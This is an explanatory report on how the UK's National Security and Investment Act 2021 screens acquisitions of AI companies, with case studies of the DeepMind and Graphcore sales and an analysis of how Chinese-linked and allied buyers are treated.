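# Foreign acquisitions of UK AI companies and national security screening

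## What does the law require when a UK AI company is sold?

The United Kingdom screens acquisitions on national security grounds under the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (the NSI Act), which came into force on 4 January 2022. The Act lets a government minister examine the purchase of a company, a stake in one, or assets such as software and patents. The minister can then clear the purchase, attach conditions, block it, or reverse it after completion. Artificial intelligence is one of 17 areas of the economy in which many buyers must get approval before they complete a purchase. Officials in the Investment Security Unit (ISU) receive notifications and run reviews on the minister's behalf.

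Few notifications lead to an in-depth review or an order. The ISU received 1,324 notifications between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), a law firm's digest of the official figures. BCLP's *UK Investment Screening* (2026), a briefing from another law firm, reports 54 in-depth reviews and nine orders for the same year, with only one order blocking a deal.

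### How a deal reaches the government

Under mandatory notification, the buyer must tell the government about the deal and wait for approval before completing it. The duty applies when the target carries on a listed activity in one of the 17 areas and the buyer's holding of its shares or votes passes 25% or 50%, or reaches 75%. It also applies when the buyer gains enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution on the company's affairs. The 25% threshold has a basis in company law, because a special resolution needs three quarters of the votes and anyone holding more than a quarter can block it. An existing shareholder who crosses a higher threshold must notify the government again.

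Parties whose deal is not subject to mandatory notification can notify the government voluntarily if they want certainty. Once the government clears a deal, it cannot review it again unless someone gave it false or misleading information. Clifford Chance counted 1,135 mandatory and 147 voluntary notifications among the 1,324 filings in 2025-26. The other 42 were requests from buyers for approval of deals they had already completed.

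Then there are deals that nobody notifies. The government can call these in, which means opening an in-depth examination on its own initiative. (It uses the same power, and the same word, when it decides that a notified deal needs a closer look.)

The duty to file under the Act does not depend on price, turnover or market share, so someone who pays a few thousand pounds for 26% of a three-person start-up has the same obligation as the buyer in a billion-pound takeover. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) notes that the Act's low thresholds force the parties to many harmless deals to file.

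The buyer does not have to be foreign either. In March 2025 the government made an order on Pen10's purchase of Amiosec, and *Acquisition of Amiosec Limited by Pen10 Ltd* (2025), the official notice, lists both companies as British.

The government can also call in the purchase of a stake of 25% or less if it gives the buyer material influence over the company's policy, although the buyer has no duty to notify the government. The official list, *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), includes an order on the purchase of 24.5% of the telecoms group BT.

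### The AI schedule

For an AI company, the duty to notify usually turns on Schedule 3 of *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), the regulations that define the 17 areas. This AI schedule defines artificial intelligence as technology for programming or training a device or software to do all of the following, with a specific objective in view:

- perceive environments through the use of data;
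- interpret data using automated processing designed to approximate cognitive abilities;
- make recommendations, predictions or decisions.

"Cognitive abilities" has its own definition, a list that includes reasoning, perception, planning and abstract thinking. Almost any modern machine-learning system would fit it.

Meeting the definition is not enough, however. The company must also carry out research into AI, or develop or produce goods, software or technology that use it, and it must do so for at least one of these purposes:

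- the identification or tracking of objects, people or events;
- advanced robotics;
- cyber security.

These purposes are the main limit on which companies fall under the AI heading. A firm that trains a model to translate novels is probably outside it, however capable the model, while even a small firm that counts cars from roadside cameras is inside. The word "events" can be read broadly. Software that spots a fraudulent payment arguably identifies an event, and a cautious lawyer would tend to file. The schedule does not mention a model's size, the computing power behind it or its general ability, so a developer of general-purpose language models is covered only if it builds them for one of the listed purposes. The company may still fall under another of the 17 headings, such as data infrastructure or computing hardware.

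This is still the 2021 wording. The government has promised to narrow it, but in late September 2026 the change was still waiting for secondary legislation, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary by Dan Spacie for the defence think tank RUSI.

The minister can review the sale of a company outside the schedule, even though there is no duty to file. Section 1 of the Act, which the High Court set out in *FTDI Holding Limited, R (on the application of) v Chancellor*, lets the minister call in a deal on reasonable suspicion that someone has gained control of a company or asset, or is about to, and that this may create a risk to national security. Neither condition requires the company to work in one of the 17 areas, though the government expects to use the power mostly in those areas and in activities closely linked to them.

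The power covers assets as well as companies. Lewis Silkin's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2023) lists source code, algorithms and trade secrets as qualifying assets, so the power can apply to a buyer who acquires only a company's code. It also covers university research. In August 2026 the government made an order on Lace Lithography's acquisition of patent applications and know-how for a chip-making technique from the University of Birmingham, according to the Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of patent applications and associated know-how for intellectual property* (2026).

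### The clock

The review period starts when the ISU accepts a filing as complete, not when the buyer sends it. BCLP reported that acceptance took an average of 11 working days for mandatory filings in 2025-26, up from seven the year before. The ISU then has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in. More than 95% of the deals it reviews go no further than this stage.

A call-in opens a second period of 30 working days. The minister can add 45 more if a risk to national security appears likely and the case needs more time. Any further extension requires the buyer's agreement, and a buyer who wants the deal has good reason to agree.

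Formal requests for information also pause the time limit on an in-depth review. Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025-26 Annual Report Published* reports that complex cases take three and a half to four months from filing to resolution. The firm equates this with about 110 working days, which would be closer to five months. Addleshaw Goddard's *National Security and Investment Act Regime* (2025) counted 21 extensions in 2024-25, up from 12 the year before, and found that the government had used one in every case that ended in an order.

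### Failing to notify

A notifiable acquisition completed without approval is legally void. The buyer risks a fine of up to £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can go to prison for up to five years. The buyer can apply for retrospective approval to make the acquisition valid.

The government has been lenient so far. BCLP found no fines or prosecutions in 2025-26, though buyers who had failed to notify the government had to give assurances that they would comply in future. For now, the rule that voids deals completed without the required approval is probably a stronger deterrent than the penalties, since a buyer without valid title will struggle to sell the shares or borrow against them.

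If nobody notified the government of a deal that has been completed, the government can call it in within six months of becoming aware of it, but no more than five years after completion. The five-year limit does not apply if the buyer was required to notify the deal and did not. Ashurst, another law firm, concluded from a 2025 High Court ruling that the six months can start when ISU staff know of the deal, even if the minister does not.

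That ruling concerned Future Technology Devices International (FTDI), a Scottish chip company. A buyer with Chinese state-linked backers completed the purchase of 80.2% of FTDI on 7 December 2021, four weeks before the Act came into force. The government called the deal in on 22 November 2023 and ordered the buyer to sell a year later. CMS's *UK High Court rejects second challenge under UK investment screening regime* explains that the government could do this because the Act covers deals completed on or after 12 November 2020, but not earlier ones.

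### What the minister may weigh

Section 3 of the Act obliges the government to publish a statement of how it expects to use the call-in power. The statement sets out three risk factors, which officials weigh together, case by case:

- **Target risk** concerns what the company does, and what someone could do with its technology, data or position in a supply chain.
- **Acquirer risk** concerns the buyer: its other holdings, its technical capabilities, its past conduct, and its ties to states or organisations that might want to harm the UK.
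- **Control risk** concerns how much say the buyer gains. Full ownership of a sensitive firm is more worrying than a passive minority stake.

An in-depth review ends with either a final notification or a final order. A final notification closes the case without conditions, and the government also issues one when the parties withdraw. A final order is binding and may impose conditions, block the acquisition or reverse it. Under section 26 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, the minister can make a final order only if satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the deal creates a risk to national security. The order must also be necessary and proportionate to that risk. Saving jobs or keeping a promising firm British-owned is not by itself a ground for an order.

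The boundary is less clear than this suggests, because the Act does not define national security. Spacie, in the RUSI commentary, argues that the concerns behind orders go well beyond the traditional meaning of the term and can include the loss of assured UK access to an important capability. In 2025, for instance, the government required the buyer of Oxford Nanoscience to keep manufacturing and supplying from the UK. From outside, such a condition looks much like industrial policy. The legal difference is that the minister has to link it to a security risk. Ashurst observed that the courts give the government wide discretion over whether that link is strong enough.

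Outsiders can rarely check how officials applied these rules. The government must publish that it has made a final order, but it does not have to publish anything about an individual deal before then.

### Who decides

The Investment Security Unit (ISU) began in the former business department and moved in February 2023 to the Cabinet Office, where the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister, became responsible for decisions. On 22 July 2026, two days after Andy Burnham became prime minister, the government published *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet that assigns the ISU to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Older guides are therefore out of date on which department is responsible for the ISU.

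The orders show the handover. *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026) records that the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster approved the sale of the FTDI stake to a new owner, with conditions, on 1 July, and that "the Secretary of State" varied that order on 4 August. "Secretary of State" also appears in October, in *Acquisition of a 100% shareholding in Truflo Marine Limited*, and on 23 November, in the Cabinet Office's *Acquisition by Simcomm Science & Technology Co., Limited and Hytera Communications* (2026).

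None of these notices identifies which Secretary of State is meant. Several can legally exercise the Act's functions, according to an annotation to the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*. But because the ISU is in BIST, the decision almost certainly belongs to that department's Secretary of State. Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* reported that Jonathan Reynolds was given that post in July. Some of the confusion among law firms may come from the government's website, which was still publishing orders under the Cabinet Office's name in late November.

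### A worked example

Suppose a US software company agrees to buy 30% of a London start-up that develops AI software to identify and track vehicles in video. The start-up falls within the AI schedule because its software uses AI to identify and track objects, and the stake takes the buyer past the 25% threshold. The buyer therefore has to notify the government. A UK buyer would have to do the same.

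The parties sign a contract that makes completion conditional on approval. On Monday 11 January 2027 the buyer submits the mandatory form through the online service described in the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment notification service* (2021). The form asks, among other things, which of the 17 areas the start-up works in, what it does there, and whether the buyer has recently filed with screening authorities abroad. If the ISU takes the average time, it accepts the form around 26 January, and the 30 working days end in the second week of March.

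Officials now apply the risk factors. If the start-up sells to car parks and the buyer is a listed company with no troubling shareholders, they will very likely clear the deal at this stage, and the government will say nothing about it publicly. They are more likely to call the deal in if the start-up's customers include the police or the armed forces, or if a fund with links to a hostile state owns part of the buyer.

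In that case, the first 30 working days of the in-depth review end around 20 April and the additional 45 end in late June, not counting any pauses to gather information. The minister might then allow the purchase on conditions, for example that the source code stays in the UK and the buyer's staff have no access to police footage. The minister could also block the purchase, but this is rare. The Competition and Markets Authority may examine the same deal separately under its merger powers, and the Cabinet Office (2026) has a written agreement with the authority covering this overlap.

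Once the acquisition is approved, the buyer can complete its purchase of the 30% stake. If it later increases the stake to 45%, it normally does not have to notify again, but it does if it increases the stake to 51%.

If the buyer had wanted only a 20% stake and a board seat, it would not have had to notify the government. It could have done so voluntarily, or completed the deal and accepted the risk that the government might call it in within the next five years.

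## What happened when DeepMind and Graphcore were sold, and what difference did the Act make?

DeepMind and Graphcore are two of the best-known British AI companies sold to foreign buyers. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, eight years before the NSI Act came into force. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, bought the chip designer Graphcore in July 2024, after a review under the Act.

### Google buys DeepMind

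At the start of 2014 DeepMind had an office on Russell Square in London and a placeholder website. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, had founded it a few years earlier with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. The website described work on "general purpose learning algorithms" and first projects in games, e-commerce and simulations, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly buying artificial intelligence startup for $400 million* (2014).

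Google confirmed the purchase but not the price, and press reports gave different figures. Engadget repeated a figure of $400 million from Re/code, the technology site that broke the story. TheDomains' *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm Deep Mind* (2014) cited a report of more than $500 million from another technology site, The Information. The Guardian's *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind for £400m* (2014) gave £400 million, or about $650 million, after correcting its first figure.

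Facebook had also tried to buy DeepMind. The Information's sources described serious talks in late 2013 but could not explain why they failed. The Guardian, citing Forbes, dated the failed attempt to December 2012. Both bidders named in these reports were American.

Two people familiar with the deal also told The Information that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. Of DeepMind's founders, Suleyman pressed Google hardest for the board, according to a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. Google made the promise privately to the seller, so the government had no part in enforcing it. For years afterwards, Google did not say who sat on the board.

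### What ministers could have done in 2014

The law that applied was the Enterprise Act 2002, the UK's general merger statute. Section 42 let a minister intervene in a merger on specified public interest grounds, including national security. But the minister could normally do so only if the merger was large enough for the competition authorities to investigate. The explanatory note to *The Enterprise Act 2002 (Turnover Test) (Amendment) Order 2020* (2020) describes the two ways a merger could qualify. Under the turnover test, the target's UK turnover had to exceed £70 million. Under the share of supply test, the merger had to create or increase a share of at least 25% of the UK supply of a product or service.

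DeepMind almost certainly failed the turnover test of £70 million in annual UK sales, because it was a young research company whose known projects were still at an early stage.

The share of supply test was more flexible, because the authorities had some freedom to decide which goods or services to count. But the merger had to increase the share, so Google and DeepMind had to be supplying the same thing. Both did AI research, but research that a company does for itself is not a supply to anyone. The 2002 Act had a separate route, without these thresholds, for certain defence contractors holding confidential information, but nothing in the press reports suggests that DeepMind was one. Ministers therefore probably had no legal means of stopping the sale.

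Under the old system, the government seldom reviewed deals on national security grounds. The lawyer Charles Livingstone, in *National Security and Investment Act 2021 – the story so far*, counted fewer than 20 such reviews in almost 20 years. The government made 15 final orders in roughly the first year of the new system.

The government lowered the old system's thresholds before replacing it. It started with military goods, computing hardware and quantum technology in 2018, and added artificial intelligence, advanced materials and cryptographic authentication in July 2020. HSF Kramer's *Merger control thresholds lowered in three sectors* (2020) explains that a minister could then intervene in the sale of an AI company with UK turnover above £1 million. The share of supply test also became easier to meet, because a target that already had 25% of a market qualified even if the deal did not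 increase that share.

The definition of AI in *The Enterprise Act 2002 (Share of Supply) (Amendment) Order 2020* covered companies doing research into AI, whatever the research was for, and DeepMind would plainly have met it. But a laboratory without customers could have escaped review, which required the company to have either £1 million of UK turnover or a quarter share of some market. The NSI Act dropped both tests for national security cases, and the 2020 turnover order lapsed on the day the Act came into force.

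### DeepMind under the present Act

The government cannot use the NSI Act to reopen the sale, because Google bought DeepMind more than six years before the cut-off date of 12 November 2020. No court or official has had to decide how the Act would have applied to the same deal, so any answer relies on analysis.

DeepMind's main published result at the time of the sale was a program that learned to play Atari video games. In a December 2013 paper, its researchers described a neural network that received the screen images and the score, and learned by trial and error which joystick moves led to more points. They used the same network design for seven games without adjusting it for each one. It outperformed earlier methods on six and an expert human player on three.

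The program easily fits the general definition in the AI schedule. It perceived an environment through data (the screen images), processed that data in a way meant to approximate learning and planning, and made decisions to achieve a specific objective, a higher score. DeepMind was also researching AI, as the schedule requires.

On the more natural reading of its purposes, the mandatory list did not cover DeepMind, though Google's lawyers might well have filed anyway to be safe. A program that plays Atari games is not cyber security, and moving a simulated joystick is hardly advanced robotics. That leaves the identification or tracking of objects, people or events. A lawyer could argue that a program that plays Breakout well must in some sense follow the ball, and so tracks an object. But the network's output was a choice of move, and following the ball was a step towards that choice. The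 researchers' purpose was to find a learning method that worked across many tasks.

So a laboratory working on general methods can fall outside the schedule because it has not yet chosen an application. If general methods matter more to national security than most single applications, the schedule is poorly designed to cover companies like DeepMind.

The minister could still have called the deal in. DeepMind was a qualifying company and Google was taking full control, so the minister would have needed only a reasonable suspicion of a risk to national security. The wide range of possible uses for DeepMind's technology could have been one ground for suspicion. Officials might also have considered Google's other holdings. The Guardian noted that Google had bought Boston Dynamics, a robotics firm with US military contracts, the month before. But Google was a listed company from a close ally,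 and the technology DeepMind had demonstrated played 1970s video games. Clearance without conditions seems the most likely outcome.

If the Act had been in force when DeepMind was sold, the minister would have found it difficult to reverse a decision not to intervene. The national press had reported the sale by 27 January 2014, so the six-month limit for calling in a deal that nobody had notified would probably have run out around the end of July. By the time DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, the minister could have done nothing. If the parties had notified the deal voluntarily and the minister had cleared it, the matter would have closed even sooner.

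Suppose, though, that the minister had found a risk and made a final order. The conditions might have included:

- keeping the core research team and the master copy of the code in London;
- asking the government's consent before moving key intellectual property abroad;
- guaranteeing British public bodies access to the technology for defence or security work.

The government has imposed conditions of this general kind in other cases, including the Oxford Nanoscience order. CMS's *Navigating UK investment screening rules amidst wave of investment in quantum technologies* notes that it also attached conditions when the US company IonQ bought Oxford Ionics, a quantum computing firm, in 2025. The minister can vary an order later, so even mild conditions in 2014 would have given the government some continuing say as the technology improved.

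The government would have found it harder to require the ethics board through an order, because a general worry about the misuse of AI would probably not have met the Act's test for making one.

### DeepMind under Google

DeepMind stayed in London, as City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* had reported it would. Google paid for research that earned little from outside customers. DeepMind's 2019 accounts recorded a loss of about £477 million, and that year its parent group wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Probably no British investor would have carried losses on that scale.

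The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had negotiated with Google for years for a more independent legal structure. One idea was a structure used by non-profit groups, on the reasoning that a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring without agreeing. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research team, and called the combined unit Google DeepMind.

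People who favour light screening cite the money and the London jobs, while those who favour heavier screening cite the failed talks, because an American parent company made the final decision on how a British laboratory would be governed. Both accounts are accurate, but neither shows what DeepMind would have become if it had stayed independent. It might have raised enough money elsewhere, or sold itself to Facebook a year later.

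### SoftBank buys Graphcore

Unlike DeepMind, Graphcore badly needed money by the time it was sold. Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles founded the Bristol company in 2016 to design processors specifically for AI, as an alternative to Nvidia's graphics chips. Investors put in nearly $700 million over the years and valued the company at about $2.8 billion in 2020.

eeNews Europe's *Could SoftBank, OpenAI buy lossmaking Graphcore* reports that Graphcore's revenue fell from $5.0 million in 2021 to $2.7 million in 2022. Its pre-tax loss for 2022 was $205 million, according to Alliance News, and it closed its offices in Norway, Japan and South Korea. A deal with Microsoft had also fallen through. US export controls then made it hard to sell to China, where many of its customers were thought to be, and Graphcore withdrew from the country before the sale. SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank buys Graphcore, the British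 chipmaking startup, to fuel its AI ambitions* (2024) reports that in October 2023 the company said it needed new capital within months.

SoftBank and Graphcore had begun a joint project on a new AI computing system more than a year before the sale, according to Orrick's *UK AI Chip Designer Graphcore Acquired by SoftBank Group* (2024), a notice from Graphcore's lawyers.

The Telegraph reported in February 2024 that Graphcore was considering a sale to a foreign buyer. Bloomberg's *UK's Graphcore Mulls Sale to Foreign Buyer, Telegraph Says* (2024) added that national security officials would have to review any such sale. The Telegraph's sources feared that scrutiny under the NSI Act would delay a sale, according to UKTN's *Bristol AI chip firm Graphcore acquired by Japan’s SoftBank*. Yahoo! Finance's *Japanese deal for AI champion Graphcore faces national security review* later described the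 ISU's review as the last hurdle before the companies could announce the deal.

The government has not said which heading Graphcore had to notify under. It was probably computing hardware, since the company designed processors. The AI schedule would have raised the same question as with DeepMind, because a general-purpose AI chip also has no single listed purpose.

Companies House's *Graphcore Limited* shows SoftBank in control from 11 July 2024. According to Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024), Toon told reporters that both the government, after a national security review, and the Competition and Markets Authority had approved the deal. SiliconANGLE also mentioned US regulatory approval and called the process unusually fast, given that news of the talks had surfaced only in February.

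Toon's statement is the main public evidence that the deal was cleared, but it does not show whether officials cleared it within the first 30 working days or called it in and later issued a final notification. The five months between the first press reports and completion are consistent with either. The date the ISU accepted the filing is not publicly known, so outsiders cannot work out how much time the review added.

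SoftBank almost certainly bought Graphcore without conditions under the Act. Graphcore does not appear in the official list, *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021*, whose update log runs to 22 April 2026, although section 29 of the Act contains an exception to the duty to publish orders. If SoftBank made promises about jobs or the Bristol headquarters, the Act does not bind it to keep them.

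### Graphcore under SoftBank

So far the company has grown. Toon said in 2024 that Graphcore had reached 500 people and was competing with companies that had tens of thousands working on the same problems. In *Graphcore Co-Founder and Executive Chair, Nigel Toon, steps down* (2026), published when he left that July, he put the workforce at nearly 1,000 and said a new global headquarters would open in Bristol in September. Graphcore had also expanded in Cambridge, London, Poland and Taiwan.

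Some of the growth is in places where Graphcore had no large operation before. Toon listed new development centres in Austin, Texas, and Bengaluru, India. In *Graphcore's IPU doing well at SoftBank*, the industry analyst Jon Peddie describes the Bengaluru site as a £1 billion campus with 500 engineering jobs. Toon did not say how many of the extra staff work in the UK.

Digital Today, citing CNBC, reported that SoftBank also paid $457 million for a single new Graphcore share in April 2026, with more funding expected during the year. That is close to the reported price of the whole company. Peddie writes that Graphcore is now developing a chip called Izanagi with Ampere, another SoftBank company, for data centres that SoftBank is helping to build. It is not settled whether the chip will carry Graphcore's name. Graphcore now has the customer it lacked, but SoftBank decides what it builds and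 for whom.

### What a review could not supply

DeepMind and Graphcore were both sold to foreign buyers with no published conditions, although ministers had no practical power over the DeepMind sale and a clear power over the Graphcore sale. The Act still made a difference in 2024, because officials could examine SoftBank's plans and ownership before it took control of Graphcore and could have stopped the purchase if they had found a serious enough risk.

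Blocking the sale would have left Graphcore short of money. Toon told reporters that the "missing ingredient" had been scale and investment. Former employees told Sifted that poor commercial and technical decisions were to blame. By either explanation, the company needed a rich and patient owner, and no British buyer came forward publicly.

British investors were among those who sold Graphcore. Alliance News reported that Chrysalis Investments expected about $56 million from the deal and that Molten Ventures received $26 million, while the Schroder British Opportunities Trust got 22% more than it had last valued its stake at. Employees with ordinary shares got nothing. The companies did not disclose the price. Press reports put it at $500 million to $600 million, though Toon disputed the lower figure, and Sifted's sources said the price was less than investors had put in.

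In the BBC's *Pioneering British AI chip designer bought by Japanese firm*, one analyst called Graphcore's sale "another bitter blow" to UK financial markets, while another was glad that the company had found an investor willing to take the risk. Peter Kyle, then the Science Secretary, welcomed an end to the uncertainty but said the sale was a reminder of the work needed to make the UK the best place to grow a business.

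The government has since begun to invest in such companies. In November 2026 its Sovereign AI programme and the state-owned British Business Bank invested in Fractile, which designs AI chips in Bristol and London, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The investment was not made under the NSI Act and does not prevent a later sale. A buyer would probably have to notify the ISU first, under the same computing hardware heading that probably applied to Graphcore.

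## Are buyers from allied countries treated differently from buyers from rivals?

The NSI Act does not distinguish between allies and rivals. It names no country and has no list of trusted or barred investors. In practice, a deal with Chinese links is far more likely to go to an in-depth review than one with American links, and all eight purchases that ministers have blocked or reversed involved buyers with Chinese or Russian links.

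### How the buyer's country counts

In the May 2024 version of its statement under section 3 of the Act, the government says it will not make judgements "based solely on an acquirer's country of origin", but origin can still be a factor. Ties to a hostile state count towards acquirer risk, though they do not automatically lead to a call-in. Ministers also consider what a foreign government could oblige the buyer to do, for example where its intelligence agencies can compel companies to share data. The government does not regard state-owned companies and sovereign wealth funds as inherently riskier.

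In the statement, the government does not name the states it considers hostile. But the law firm Linklaters concluded in *The UK government updates the NSIA guidance* (2024) that some of the criteria, especially the one about laws that compel companies to help the security services, clearly point to closer scrutiny of Chinese investors.

Two of the statement's worked examples concern AI. In the first, a British investor buys 49% of an AI start-up. Ministers might call the deal in even though the buyer seems harmless, because the technology could have military uses and a complex fund structure hides the ultimate owners. In the second, a university transfers research on AI in robotics to a logistics company. The concern is that a minority shareholder in the company is an investment firm from a country whose government can obtain private-sector data.

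Officials look beyond the company that signs the contract to whoever owns it. Similarly, the official statistics record an "origin of investment" for each buyer, based on where the buyer or its ultimate owner is headquartered, as the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys explains in *The National Security and Investment Act, Five Years On*. Buying through a holding company in a third country therefore does not remove the ultimate owner's country from the record.

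### Who gets called in

In 2025-26, the ISU received 1,324 notifications and the government issued 60 call-in notices, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). Six of the notices concerned deals that nobody had notified.

The table compares each origin's share of accepted notifications with its share of call-ins, across all 17 areas of the economy. The shares come from BCLP and White & Case's *UK FDI*, and the final orders come from Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026). A ratio of 1 means that an origin's share of call-ins equals its share of notifications.

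| Origin of investment | Share of notifications | Share of call-ins | Ratio | Final orders (of nine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2% | 30% | 15 | 3 |
| United States | 28% | 23% | 0.8 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 72% | 52% | 0.7 | 5 |

The ISU accepted 1,242 notifications, of which about 25 (2%) had Chinese links. Chinese-linked deals made up 18 (30%) of the call-ins. Even if all six called-in deals that nobody had notified were Chinese-linked, about half of the Chinese-linked notifications would have gone to an in-depth review. For American-linked deals, it was about 14 out of 350, or 4%.

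The ratio of 15 is rough. A published figure of 2% could be anything between 1.5% and 2.5% before rounding, which puts the ratio between 12 and 20, and Charles Russell Speechlys give China's share of notifications as only 1-2%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a deal can count under several countries, as when a British fund and a Chinese fund buy a company together.

More seriously, the shares do not show what each group was buying. If Chinese buyers mostly pursue technology with military uses, while American buyers also acquire ordinary government suppliers, a reviewer who ignored nationality would still call in a larger share of the Chinese deals. The figures may also understate any difference in treatment, since Chinese investors who expect a refusal may never make an offer. Rounding and double counting cannot explain the gap between 15 and 1. Buyers' different targets could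 explain part of it, but outsiders cannot measure how much.

China's share of call-ins has fallen since the Act's first full year. The deal counts in the next table are estimates based on the percentages.

| Year | All call-ins | China's share | Chinese-linked call-ins | Final orders with Chinese links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-23 | 65 | 42% | about 27 | 8 of 15 |
| 2023-24 | 41 | 41% | about 17 | 0 of 5 |
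| 2024-25 | 56 | 32% | about 18 | 7 of 17 |
| 2025-26 | 60 | 30% | about 18 | 3 of 9 |

Officials are examining about as many Chinese deals as in 2023-24. China's share has fallen recently because the government called in more deals from everywhere else.

### What happens after a call-in

Once a deal is under in-depth review, the chance of a final order is similar for Chinese-, British- and American-linked buyers, at roughly one case in six. Travers Smith reports that 32% of the 44 final notifications in 2025-26, which clear a deal without an order, involved Chinese-linked buyers. That is about 14 deals, compared with three final orders. British-linked buyers received about 25 final notifications and five final orders, and American-linked buyers received 11 and two.

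The year before, ministers made far more orders, but the rates for British and Chinese buyers were again close. For each group, just under half of the completed reviews ended in an order.

Called-in Chinese deals were no less likely than others to end in an order in either year, which is some evidence against the charge that officials are biased and call them in without good grounds. The evidence is weak because the numbers are small and some deals count under both countries. Some final notifications may also record withdrawals, although only one Chinese-linked buyer withdrew after a call-in in 2025-26. An order can also range from a modest security condition to a complete block, so buyers could be treated very differently even if the rates are similar.

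### The deals ministers stopped

The difference between buyers is clearest in the deals the government has blocked. BCLP counted eight between January 2022 and September 2026. Seven involved buyers with Chinese links, including Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent, which had to sell its factory in Newport. The eighth involved LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian businessmen, which had to sell the broadband company Upp.

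The first block, in July 2022, is also the closest to AI. The business secretary stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision sensors to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. An ordinary camera sends whole images to a separate computer. *SCAMP Vision Sensor*, the university's web page for the project, describes a chip with a small processor in every pixel, which analyses the scene itself and sends out only results, such as how things are moving or where the points of interest are. This makes the camera fast and saves power, which would be as useful in a drone or a missile as in a robot.

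According to Bray's *Britain blocks Chinese company's deal*, the buyer made 3D rendering technology for architectural design, multimedia displays and animation. The licence would have let it develop, manufacture and sell products that used the sensors.

In *Publication of notice of final order* (2022), BEIS, then the business department, gave three brief reasons. The technology had both civilian and military uses, someone could use it to build capabilities that might threaten the UK, and the risk would arise when the intellectual property passed to this buyer. The notice does not mention China or explain why this buyer posed a risk, so it is unclear whether officials had found a particular link to the Chinese armed forces or were worried about any transfer to a firm in Beijing.

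The licence was an asset deal, so the university did not have to notify it. *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022), a note by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, records that the ISU received a voluntary notification.

Ministers were more open about their concerns over the buyers' country in the case of FTDI, the Scottish chip company. Their stated reasons included the transfer of British semiconductor technology to China, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK Court Confirms High Bar to Challenging Government's FDI Decisions*. That concern was consistent with the buyers' plan to fill a gap in China's market for high-end interface chips, as reported in Caixin Global's *Chinese Consortium Forced to Sell UK Chipmaker FTDI in National Security Crackdown* (2026).

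The only acquisition blocked in 2025-26 also involved technology that could have military uses. In August 2025, ministers stopped a Chinese materials company from acquiring assets of Versarien, a British graphene business (UK government, *Acquisition of tangible and intangible assets held by Versarien Plc*, 2025).

In June 2026 ministers stopped Shenzhen HYT from buying TTG Global Solutions, a British communications company. The buyer, which Morgan Lewis' *Hytera's Acquisition of UK Communications Provider Blocked Under NSIA* (2026) calls Hytera, is a listed Chinese telecoms group that is partly state-owned. The stated concerns were TTG's role as a supplier to critical national infrastructure and its access to sensitive data, according to *UK blocks China's Shenzhen HYT from buying TTG Global* (Menon, 2026). TTG's customers also include government bodies and the emergency services. Ministers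 feared that the buyer could see sensitive data or interrupt services, whereas their concern in the Manchester case was what the buyer could build. An AI company with police or health service customers could raise the same fears about data and services even if its technology were ordinary.

### What allied buyers meet instead

Ministers impose no conditions on many allied buyers, and apparently imposed none on SoftBank when it bought Graphcore. When they intervene, they usually allow the purchase but require the buyer to keep something in the UK.

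Oxford Nanoscience is a clear example. It makes dilution refrigerators, which cool quantum computing equipment to a fraction of a degree above absolute zero. In December 2025 ministers allowed Quantum Design International, an instrument maker based in San Diego, to buy the company through a British subsidiary. The UK government's *Acquisition of 100% of shareholding in Oxford Nanoscience Limited* (2025) sets out two conditions:

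- The parties must keep the capability to develop and produce the refrigerators in the UK, at a level that meets demand from government projects.
- They must continue to supply and service the refrigerators for current and future government projects, subject to funding on reasonable commercial terms.

The notice names only one risk, to the UK's continued access to the refrigerators. It does not suggest that the buyer would pass the technology to anyone hostile. Dechert describe similar conditions placed on the American company IonQ when it bought Oxford Ionics.

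The August 2026 order on Lace Lithography allows a closer comparison with the Manchester case, because both involved the transfer of university research with possible military value. Lace was buying a way of making chips with beams of atoms. But Lace is Norwegian, and the UK approved its purchase with conditions (Menon, 2026, *Norway's Lace gains conditional UK approval to buy Birmingham University chip IP*). This fits the pattern, but it cannot prove that nationality decided the outcome, because the technologies are different and the decisions are four years apart.

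Ministers can also impose conditions on Chinese buyers, though these may serve a different purpose. When a Sichuan investor acquired the aerospace group Ligeance, ministers required both companies to remove their representatives from the board of a sensitive subsidiary and to give the UK government an observer's seat there, Dechert notes. These conditions limited the buyer's influence over the subsidiary, whereas those on the American buyers required them to keep supplying the government.

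The UK government does not always block Hong Kong buyers. The day after publishing the Oxford Nanoscience order, it published one on a Hong Kong company that had increased its stake in Investigo, a British recruitment firm. That order, *Acquisition of Investigo Limited by Career International AP (Hong Kong) Limited* (2025), was one of the eight that year that did not block a deal.

### Case by case, or country by country?

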